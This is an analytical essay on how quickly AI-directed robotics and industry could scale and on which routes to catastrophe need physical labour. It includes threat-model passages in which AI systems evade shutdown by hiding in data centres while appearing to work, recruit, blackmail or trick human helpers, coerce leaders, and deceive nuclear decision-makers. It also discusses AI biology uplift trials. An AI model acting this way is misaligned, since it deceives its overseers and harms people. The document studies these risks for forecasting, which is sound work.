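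Machines and materials would also limit output. AI direction could get more from existing equipment by running it for longer hours, but better instructions would not let a furnace melt ten times as much steel. Further growth would require more furnaces, mines and power stations. Tenfold is therefore better read as an upper estimate of what AI-directed labour could achieve after years of construction. The gain would also happen only once, because AI can't produce more human workers.

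### Two derivations of a one-year doubling time

In the second phase, machines replace human workers and growth can compound. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently. Forethought uses two rough methods to estimate how quickly the stock could double if machines did all the work, using present-day physical technology and plentiful AI.

One method compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce each year. If factories and equipment worth $1 billion produce $1 billion of new equipment a year, the stock could double in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives capital of "$5.4bn" and yearly value added (the value of output minus the cost of purchased materials and services) of "$2.6bn". Both figures must be in trillions. The National Association of Manufacturers, a US trade group, reported value added at a yearly rate of $2.8 to $2.9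 trillion in late 2022 (*Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022*, 2023). Thomas's *U.S. Production*, written for the US standards agency NIST, gives $2.9 trillion for 2025.

The mistake does not affect the result, because the units cancel:

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought's summary table also inverts this formula. Dividing value added by capital gives a growth rate of 0.48 a year, not a doubling time. The figure of 2.1 years assumes that new factories produce nothing until the whole stock has doubled. If they start producing at once, growth compounds and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.48, or about 1.4 years.

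Forethought then adjusts the 2.1-year doubling time. Building factories quickly costs more, and about half of the value added pays for human labour, which robots would have to replace at some cost. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh both costs, and better management by AI to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to roughly one year or less.

This method treats all manufacturing as if it could make capital goods, including biscuit factories, which add value but cannot make machine tools. The capital figure also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, and power stations need a lot of capital relative to their output.

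The other method estimates how long a humanoid would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive as the average person, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast for a doubling time, because the robot's price covers only a small share of the factory that made it. Suppose the maker normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years. If the number of robots doubled in one year, that year's robots would have to pay for a whole new set of factories, and the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high. If doubling took two years, it would be five times as high. A robot would earn $480,000 in those two years, 4.8 times its price. (Forethought says six times, which seems to be an arithmetic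 error.) Factories account for only part of the price, so the robot's earnings could still cover the higher cost. Forethought therefore lengthens its estimate to one to two years, then shortens it to about one year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of the robot's price.

Human wages are a weak basis for this calculation, because a robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce, and its value would fall as robots multiplied. But investors could speed up growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that robots need not finance their own growth, because high returns would attract outside money until the market was full. With that money available, growth would be limited by the speed of construction.

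Forethought gives this second method less weight. The main text puts the first doubling time "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years". The longer figure is closer to past growth rates, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

Growth could then accelerate as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Forethought estimates from other industries that the stock of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The stock would then grow 512-fold in 5.25 years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant growth rate. Forethought admits it has no trustworthy data on this for robots.

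Forethought uses animals to estimate how fast machines could multiply in the nanotechnology phase. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These animals show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but neither makes chips or steel. A forecaster should assign such machines a separate probability rather than extrapolate to them from earlier growth.

### Binder's input-output calculation

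Binder avoids some of these problems by following the whole supply chain with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the US tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which cover 402 industries, with records of the buildings and equipment that each industry holds.

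The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose, for example, that an automated economy makes only machines and needs $100 of them to produce $100 of new ones a year. It uses up $40 of that output as materials and parts, and $10 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $50 expands the stock at a rate of 0.5 a year, so the economy doubles in about 1.4 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.5).

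With many industries, the calculation also has to find the best mix of them. If *x* lists the output of every industry, the condition is:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

*A* contains the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the yearly replacement of worn-out capital, and *B* the capital it needs. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. In that mix, all the industries grow at rate *g* and nothing is left for people to consume.

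Binder's full calculation, in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the costs and delays one at a time. These are the results if every plant ran day and night, with pauses for maintenance.

| Included in the calculation | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
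| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Some output consumed by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time. Binder assumes a humanoid body costs $30,000, but if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as assumed, the doubling time in the second row rises only to 1.5 years. Most of the effort would go into the factories and equipment that robots work with. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output, while machinery rises from 1.1% of today's economy to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

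Energy has a larger effect. Building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the remaining oil, and replacing that oil with coal would do great damage to the climate. With an entirely electric supply, Binder gets growth rates of 0.45 a year for solar power and 0.50 for nuclear, or doubling times of about 1.5 and 1.4 years, before accounting for construction delays. The solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed with a reader that this was far too little, so the doubling time for solar is probably longer than 1.5 years.

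Binder also thinks factories designed for machines could double in four to eight months. They would not need offices or payroll departments, and could use older methods that required more labour but less equipment. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but used less capital per ton of steel. That trade-off would be an advantage if robots were cheap.

Construction delays limit that gain. In a simple model, capital would grow at a rate *a* without delays, but each new machine takes *L* years to become productive, so the actual growth rate is *g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*). If *a* is 1 and *L* is half a year, the stock doubles in 11.8 months. Making the factories twice as productive (*a* = 2) shortens the doubling time to 7.3 months, rather than halving it to 5.9. The four-to-eight-month estimate also combines several uncertain adjustments, so one to two years is a safer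 range for early automated industry.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but few machine tools, and it has almost no capable robots. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition between these economies, using a simpler table of 71 sectors and holding people's consumption at its present level. Binder takes electricity and other utilities as the best measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to multiply.

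If plants keep their current hours, utilities take 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 years the second and 1.5 years the third. If plants run day and night, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, but a half-year construction delay and a 50% savings rate lengthen it to 4.3 years. Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for reuse saves a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses contain little that a factory needs.

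An early shortage of investment would delay growth surprisingly little. In a still simpler version of the model, investors put 13% of national income into an automated sector that reinvests all its own output, and the economy doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. This 130-fold cut in investment adds only about seven years because the automated sector soon grows mainly from its own output.

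Robots multiply much faster than the economy as a whole. Their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run day and night. Binder finds this broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's figure of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. For catastrophe forecasting, the number of robots is usually the more relevant measure, since AI systems could run a small industry of their own without doubling the world's electricity supply.

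The model assumes an ideal planner who starts with mature automation and always invests in the right sectors. Real investors would make mistakes and compete for the same equipment, and early automated factories would break down. But automation would probably spread gradually beforehand, so the economy would already have begun to change when the last human jobs disappeared. It is unclear which effect is larger.

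### Tasks that resist automation

Economists have objected most to the assumption that machines can do every necessary task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that machines can't do well "weak links". In their model, every task is essential and more of one cannot fully make up for less of another. If people could wire only 1,000 robots a day, a factory could produce only that many, even with unlimited motors.

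Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to US economic history and then ran it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060. In both cases growth accelerates for decades, and the explosion comes only after machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary. They call one measurement "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year.

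Binder replies that workers replaced by machines can move to the tasks that still need people. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold (4.3 doublings) before the economy runs out of workers. Binder expects AI to be able to do those tasks too by then.

Binder's reply holds only if the remaining tasks take up a twentieth of the workforce and almost anyone can learn them. If they take up a fifth, production can grow only fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings. If they require technicians who understand a particular chip-making machine, millions of former drivers and cashiers will not help much. The reply also does not apply to self-sufficient AI, which would have no people to do the remaining tasks.

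Manual work could also need far more computing than Binder assumes. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes 10^21 operations for each hour of human physical work. That is about 280 times Binder's central assumption of 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. In the numerical example using the higher figure, people keep doing the physical tasks for decades, and human labour's share of income reaches zero only by year 100. The higher figure is an assumption meant to represent Moravec's paradox, not a measurement, and today's robots already perform some tasks with far less computing. Binder accepts that costs 1,000 times higher than assumed could slow growth severely, but expects them to fall quickly.

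Chips could be a bottleneck even if robots need little computing. A reader of Binder's series argued that the most advanced chip factories have such long lead times that extra money might not speed them up enough. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital required, but conceded that the tables might hide a shortage inside a larger sector. A table of about 400 industries averages specialised parts, such as reducers, with ordinary ones, so it can show plenty of machinery while factories wait for a particular gear. Such shortages end as suppliers expand, so they threaten the first few doublings more than later ones.

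### Adoption, regulation and demand

Companies may be slow to adopt robots even after the robots work. Binder calls a few years of delay a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is fair when asking whether an industrial explosion will happen, but less helpful for estimating the risk in a particular year, since a five-year delay could move most of the danger from one decade to the next. Slow adoption also affects when growth starts more than how fast it goes later, because a few companies that reinvest everything can outgrow the rest.

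Binder argues that regulation could halt this growth completely only if every country permanently refused enormous profits. If one state banned the robots, factories would move to a neighbouring one. The argument is weaker for the early years, when a new automated industry would still depend on chips, reducers and machine tools from a small number of suppliers, many of them in China's manufacturing clusters. A few governments acting together could then slow the industry considerably, although the military reasons for refusing to slow down make such cooperation harder. Those governments would lose that influence once the industry could make all its own parts.

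Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that demand could also limit growth. If owners spent all their income on new factories and consumers bought no more than before, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse. The essay also argues that adding more of one input brings smaller and smaller gains. That argument applies less to Binder's model, in which workers, machines and buildings all increase together and growth needs no new ideas.

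Demand would probably be sufficient for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least 3.3 doublings. After that, growth would depend on what the owners wanted, and rival governments could want weapons almost without limit. A lack of demand would not constrain AI systems that had taken control and were expanding industry for their own purposes.

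### From robot skill to robot numbers

All these doubling times assume that full automation has already happened. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder largely accepts this. The series describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and adds that the economists may be right. Jones and Tonetti mainly disagree with Binder about when machines will take over the last tasks. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance and date of full automation separately, and apply a doubling time only to cases where it happens.

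Suppose better controllers make robots capable of most manual work in 2034, the previous section's median for that case. Assume also that people take three years to expand production, and that 10 million capable robots exist at the end of 2037. That number would have to double 3.3 times to reach 100 million and 6.6 times to reach a billion.

| Robot doubling time | 100 million robots | 1 billion robots |
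|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2041 | 2044 |
| 2 years | 2044 | 2051 |
| 4 years | 2051 | 2064 |

The one-year row is close to the estimates by Forethought and Binder, and requires machines to do every essential task almost as soon as they can do most of them. The two-year row matches the growth of the fastest-growing consumer and energy products of recent decades, and Binder's result when people consume part of the output. The four-year row would fit a world where weak links or regulation kept people involved. Two years seems the best central estimate because it doesn't require everything to go right at once. If robots' bodies are the main bottleneck and capable machines arrive in 2046, every date in the table moves 12 years later.

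## Catastrophes that AI could bring about without capable robots

AI could cause some catastrophes long before robots can do most manual work, because people or existing equipment could perform the physical steps. The table lists those steps for four routes to civilisation-scale harm.

| Route | Physical step that remains | Who or what performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on networked infrastructure | Opening breakers, closing valves, stopping pumps | Equipment already in place |
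| AI systems that pay, persuade or coerce people | Building, moving and operating things | Recruits, who may not know the purpose |
| Political and institutional control | Carrying out orders | Officials, employees, police and soldiers |
| Humans who use AI to build weapons | Laboratory or factory work | The people who want the weapon |

These routes can overlap. For example, an AI system could persuade people to build a weapon, and a human group could use AI to attack a power grid.

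### Attacks on networked infrastructure

Breaking into a power grid's control software is purely cognitive work, and AI systems are getting better at this kind of task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. If that pace continued, the length would exceed four hours by December 2026 (2^(17/8) ≈ 4.4). In the 2025 tests, however, models rarely completed the later stages of a simulated attack on a computer network.

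Past cyberattacks that affected physical facilities did limited damage. For *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), Lee asked the cybersecurity expert Matthew Middelsteadt for the most important recent examples, and he named three from the previous 15 years. In 2010, a computer worm slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, but workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. In 2021, an attack on the billing system of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States shut the pipeline for a few days and caused brief fuel shortages. Lee concluded that such attacks would still be only a nuisance even if AI made them 100 times as common and ten times as damaging.

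Three attacks in 15 years is one every five years, so a hundredfold increase would mean 20 a year. If each affected ten times as many people as the Ukrainian one, two million people would lose power for a few hours 20 times a year. That would be expensive, but it would cause far fewer than the 800 million deaths that forecasters use as a threshold for severe damage.

In this calculation, Lee assumes that the attacks remain separate and that workers can quickly restore service. If an attacker disabled many grids at once, repair crews could not help neighbouring grids, and a long blackout would also stop water pumps and fuel deliveries. None of the three cases shows how well societies would cope with that. Defenders will have AI too, and Middelsteadt recommends running safety-critical systems on separate networks controlled by workers on site. Infrastructure attacks could come early, but on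 present evidence they seem unlikely to kill 10% of humanity unless they cause very long blackouts across much of the world.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if they had no bodies and were no more intelligent than people. He considers only whether AI systems would succeed if they worked together to do this, not why they would want to.

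Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Suppose a company trains a system that can do anything a remote worker can do. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. For example, if training takes 10^30 operations and each copy uses 10^14 operations a second, one copy uses about 3.2 × 10^21 operations a year, so the computing used for training could run roughly 300 million copies for a year.

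Several hundred million copies of an AI would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so their number could soon reach billions. Karnofsky compares them to a population on another planet, about as large and skilled as humanity, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would consider that a serious threat, even though the attackers could not touch anything on Earth.

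The obvious defence is to switch off the computers, but Karnofsky expects the AI systems to find places where people could not easily shut them down. Human allies could rent property and servers for them, or the systems could secretly use a company's data centre while appearing to do their assigned work. Once secure, they could recruit more allies and develop weapons.

An important objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, some of which could protect people from the others. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help if the AI systems all had different goals from humans and coordinated against them. His reply depends heavily on this premise. Copies of one model might coordinate easily, but the defenders would also have a huge population of AI workers unless the systems of rival companies and governments joined those copies.

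Karnofsky's argument also depends on more physical capability than the phrase "without bodies" suggests. In his scenarios, the AI systems eventually build factories, robots and military equipment. Until capable robots exist, people would have to do that work. AI systems could therefore begin a takeover without bodies, but to complete it by force they would need a lot of human labour, control of existing weapons, or a new weapon that took very little labour to make.

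### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might find such a weapon. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

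This argument relies on the quality of the AI's thinking, whereas Karnofsky's relies on the number of AI workers. A better plan could in principle need fewer people, less equipment and fewer attempts. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI could get helpers by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people. They point out that crime bosses have run their organisations from prison.

They also give examples of software that influenced crowds. AI models planned a storytelling event and invited people, and another model drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to win supporters.

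These examples show that AI can get many people to do things that are easy and harmless. Going to a parade takes an evening, whereas helping to make a weapon could take months of skilled and secret work. But Yudkowsky and Soares's claim requires only two helpers, who could be very unusual people. It therefore depends more on whether any plan could reduce the physical work to something two people could do than on how persuadable most people are. Nobody can test this directly, because no superintelligence exists.

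### Whether people would act as an AI's hands

Lee doubts that an AI could get enough help. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that an atomic bomb was possible, but he could not build one alone. The Manhattan Project took six years, billions of dollars and tens of thousands of workers, and President Truman, not the physicists, decided how to use the bombs. Lee expects that an AI with an idea for a new weapon would also need people to build the weapon, and would then have to stop them from taking control of it.

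Lee concedes that an AI might trick some people into sending it money, but argues that a secret project needs helpers who will stay loyal for months or years. People trust old friends more than strangers, and in-person conversations persuade them more than written messages, but an AI has no friends and can't meet anyone. In a comment thread at Understanding AI, a reply that appears to be Lee's adds that much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads. If a stranger began asking several employees oddly specific questions, the organisation would probably notice and tell them to stop answering.

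The claim that an AI has no friends looks weaker than it did in 2023. UK AISI found that over a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that models were becoming more persuasive. Some people evidently form attachments to AI systems, but they wouldn't necessarily commit crimes for them.

An AI may find it easier to get money than loyal human helpers. In UK AISI's tests of the skills that an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, the leading models did best at simplified tasks that involved obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. A reader in the Understanding AI thread argued that a tireless AI could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Those people would not need to be loyal if they did not know what they were helping to build.

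A plan is much harder to keep secret when more people must know about it. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance per month of exposing the plan, independently of the others. A plan with two helpers then has a 79% chance of staying secret for a year (0.99^24). With ten helpers the chance is 30% (0.99^120), and with 100 it is about six in a million. The 1% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why Lee's objection is much stronger against a plan that needs a large conspiracy than against one that needs two helpers.

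### Political and institutional control

An AI system that controlled a government or a large company would not have to recruit a secret workforce, because officials and employees already carry out instructions. They could build factories, move money or arrest people without knowing that an AI had made the decision.

Karnofsky describes two ways AI systems could gain this kind of control. Companies could give them a growing role in important decisions because it is profitable, or the systems could threaten political leaders and chief executives into cooperating. The first has begun in a limited way. UK AISI reports that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets, though this is still very far from giving them control of a state.

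The main uncertainty is what people would do once they realised that their orders came from an AI. Employees can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. As long as machines can't replace these people, their refusal could undo the AI's control, so that control might not yet amount to a takeover. But refusal works only if enough people act together, and a society that relied on AI for its hospitals and food supply might suffer serious harm if it switched the systems off.

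This route is hard to date because there may be no clear moment when control passes to AI. A forecaster could track how many important decisions AI systems make without human review, and whether people could still reverse them.

### What laboratory trials show about hands-on skill

Human groups that use AI to build weapons already have people willing to do the physical work, but they may lack the skill. The best evidence on whether AI can supply that skill comes from biology.

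AI systems do very well on written tests. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on questions about solving laboratory problems in the experts' own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on several of the tests.

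UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure, compared with a group using only the internet. Their success rate was higher by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that group's odds would have been 0.25 (20 ÷ 80). Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 for the AI group, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

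Results in real laboratories have been much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked independently, without a teacher or written instructions, on tasks that represented the steps of making a virus.

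Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the procedures, though both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a modest one.

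An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a more favourable result but only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees without laboratory experience to complete a harmless task. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the total with AI was four. The paper reports a total of three for the group without AI, although its own counts add up to two. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot provides little evidence about what novices could do without human help.

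In other studies by UK AISI, novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the AI more were more likely to succeed. This could mean that the AI helped, or that persistent people both asked more questions and did better work.

Sceptics usually explain the Active Site result by tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to put into words and has to be learned through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that bad advice from the AI also contributed. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to choose a workable plan, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan, which would raise the success rate to 41%. People who used a workable plan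 may also have been more careful workers, so 41% could overstate how well the others would have done with better advice.

Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Part of the barrier that seemed physical was therefore cognitive, and better AI can remove that part without progress in robotics. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of the barrier remains.

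Hands-on laboratory work may also be easier to learn than sceptics assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that novices can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. The Active Site trial suggests that eight weeks without a teacher is too short for most people to complete a long procedure, but it did not test what they could do after a year, or how much AI would help a trained biologist.

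AI systems also still fall short on expert judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to apply it. The score may understate the agents' ability, because the laboratory's choices were not necessarily the best ones.

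### Turning trial results into a forecast

Forecasters had expected AI to help far more in the Active Site trial than it did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%.

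Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the respondents learned the trial's results. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, their median was 0.7%. They thought such a result was unlikely soon, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

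An outbreak risk of 0.2% a year adds up to about 2% over ten years (1 − 0.998^10). But an outbreak could meet this definition with 100,000 deaths, while severe damage to civilisation means over 800 million, 8,000 times as many. To turn the 2% into the chance of a civilisational catastrophe, a forecaster has to estimate what share of these outbreaks would become that large. The forecasts also include accidents that have nothing to do with AI, so AI's contribution would be smaller still.

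### How much physical testing a plan would need

Even skilled and willing helpers might have to build and test a design many times. In the Understanding AI thread, the reply that appears to be Lee's uses rockets as an example. A million fast AI systems could design a rocket sooner than a human team, but someone would still have to build and launch it. A simulation leaves things out, and only a physical test can show whether they matter. A supplier might also deliver a part that doesn't match its specifications.

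A reader replied that engineers build new skyscrapers without first seeing several prototypes collapse. AI could learn from the enormous record of past tests, and would need so few new ones that it could stay ahead of the people trying to stop it. But skyscrapers work the first time because engineers have tested the materials and built many similar structures. The number of tests a design needs probably depends on how far it departs from anything people have already built, so a completely new weapon would likely need more tests than a new skyscraper.

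Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes making such disputes more concrete by choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do and which actuators it has, and estimating how long development would take. Suppose a project needs 104 weeks of design and 50 two-week rounds of testing, or 204 weeks in total. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, the project still takes about 101 weeks. If the AI can also halve the number of tests, it takes about 51. The claim that a superintelligence would need only a few helpers therefore requires it to get the design right after very few experiments, which faster thinking alone does not guarantee.

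### Ranking the routes by how much a robotics lag would hinder them

Suppose that AI keeps improving at mental work while robots stay at their present level for 20 years. The list orders routes to catastrophe by how much the lack of progress in robotics would hinder them, starting with the least hindered. The order does not reflect how likely or how deadly they are.

1. Attacks on networked infrastructure would hardly be affected, because the equipment that does the damage is already in place. The lag would even help the defenders slightly if it kept more workers on site who could bypass the computers.

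2. Political and institutional control could also begin without robots, since human staff would carry out the orders. The lag would make that control harder to keep, because the staff could refuse.

3. Human groups could still build weapons, but novices would have to learn the hands-on skills that a capable laboratory robot could otherwise supply. The effect would differ between weapons. The essay *AI and cheap weapons* explains that nuclear weapons require large-scale industry however good the technical advice is, whereas know-how is the main obstacle to biological ones. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and still struggled to make biological weapons. AI advice could therefore raise the biological risk well before robots improve. Governments that build nuclear weapons already have factories and workers, so the lag would not stop them either.

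4. An AI that relied on a few recruited helpers would lose the option of using robots in their place. This would matter little if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that two assistants might be enough. If the plan needed many rounds of testing, each round would give the helpers another chance to make a mistake, change their minds or attract attention.

5. A large population of AI systems that tried to build its own military forces would face the greatest difficulty. People would have to construct its factories and weapons, and a growing number of them would have to be deceived, coerced or willing to fight other humans.

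## Catastrophes that depend on machines doing the physical work

An AI system could use human helpers to cause enormous damage, but if everyone died, the helpers would die too. The AI's hardware would then eventually fail unless machines could run power stations, mines and chip factories. To kill everyone and keep running indefinitely, an AI system would therefore need capable robots or something that could replace them.

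### Why killing everyone could also destroy the AI

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI system that depended on today's economy would destroy itself by killing all humans. Data centres draw electricity from grids that people operate, and those grids have many parts that break. Chips last about five to seven years. If they lasted six years on average and failed at a constant rate, 19% would still work ten years after the last chip factory closed (e^(−10/6) ≈ 0.19), and 4% after 20 years.

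Replacing the chips would be much harder than keeping the power running. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needs more than 5,000 suppliers, according to the blogger dnhkng in *The Silicon Leash*. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* notes that new data centres also need electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians. Even Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, The Spectator reports.

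A very intelligent AI might work out how to do all this itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI would be risking its future on untested skills, and that people would more easily notice it practising chip manufacture than lying about its goals. This reply looks weak if companies use AI systems to run factories and power stations, because the practice would then be part of the job and nobody would see it as a warning.

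An AI might also not care whether it survives. AI Impacts thinks an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone, but concedes that people sometimes commit murder-suicide.

A commenter on the essay agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. Salvage could shorten that time. A few robots could connect chips to rooftop solar panels and car batteries, so they wouldn't need a grid, and then build more robots from abandoned machines. But each robot would have to build more than one working successor before it wore out. Suppose 1,000 robots build 1.5 successors each, but each generation is cruder and builds 20% fewer per robot. The next four generations would number 1,500, 1,800, 1,728 and 1,327, and later ones would keep shrinking. Salvage could therefore sustain a small AI population for years and still fail, unless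 the robots learned to make good parts before the old ones ran out.

In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. To do so and survive, an AI would have to be self-sufficient by about 2036. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI by then is more likely than not, while Lee thinks it very unlikely. People who used AI to make weapons would not need it to be self-sufficient.

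### RAND's extinction study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, examined whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to prove this wrong. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

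The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusions on the three cases it examined.

| Case | Main obstacle to extinction | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The world's 12,000 or so warheads cannot reach everyone or contaminate all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive the first wave | Unable to say whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out |
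| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | Someone would have to make vast quantities of heat-trapping gas in secret | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would be instrumental |

In the nuclear case, a government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people making those decisions, or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Vermeer expects some people would survive even if an AI launched every warhead. This does not rule out severe damage, since a nuclear war could kill far more than 800 million people without causing extinction.

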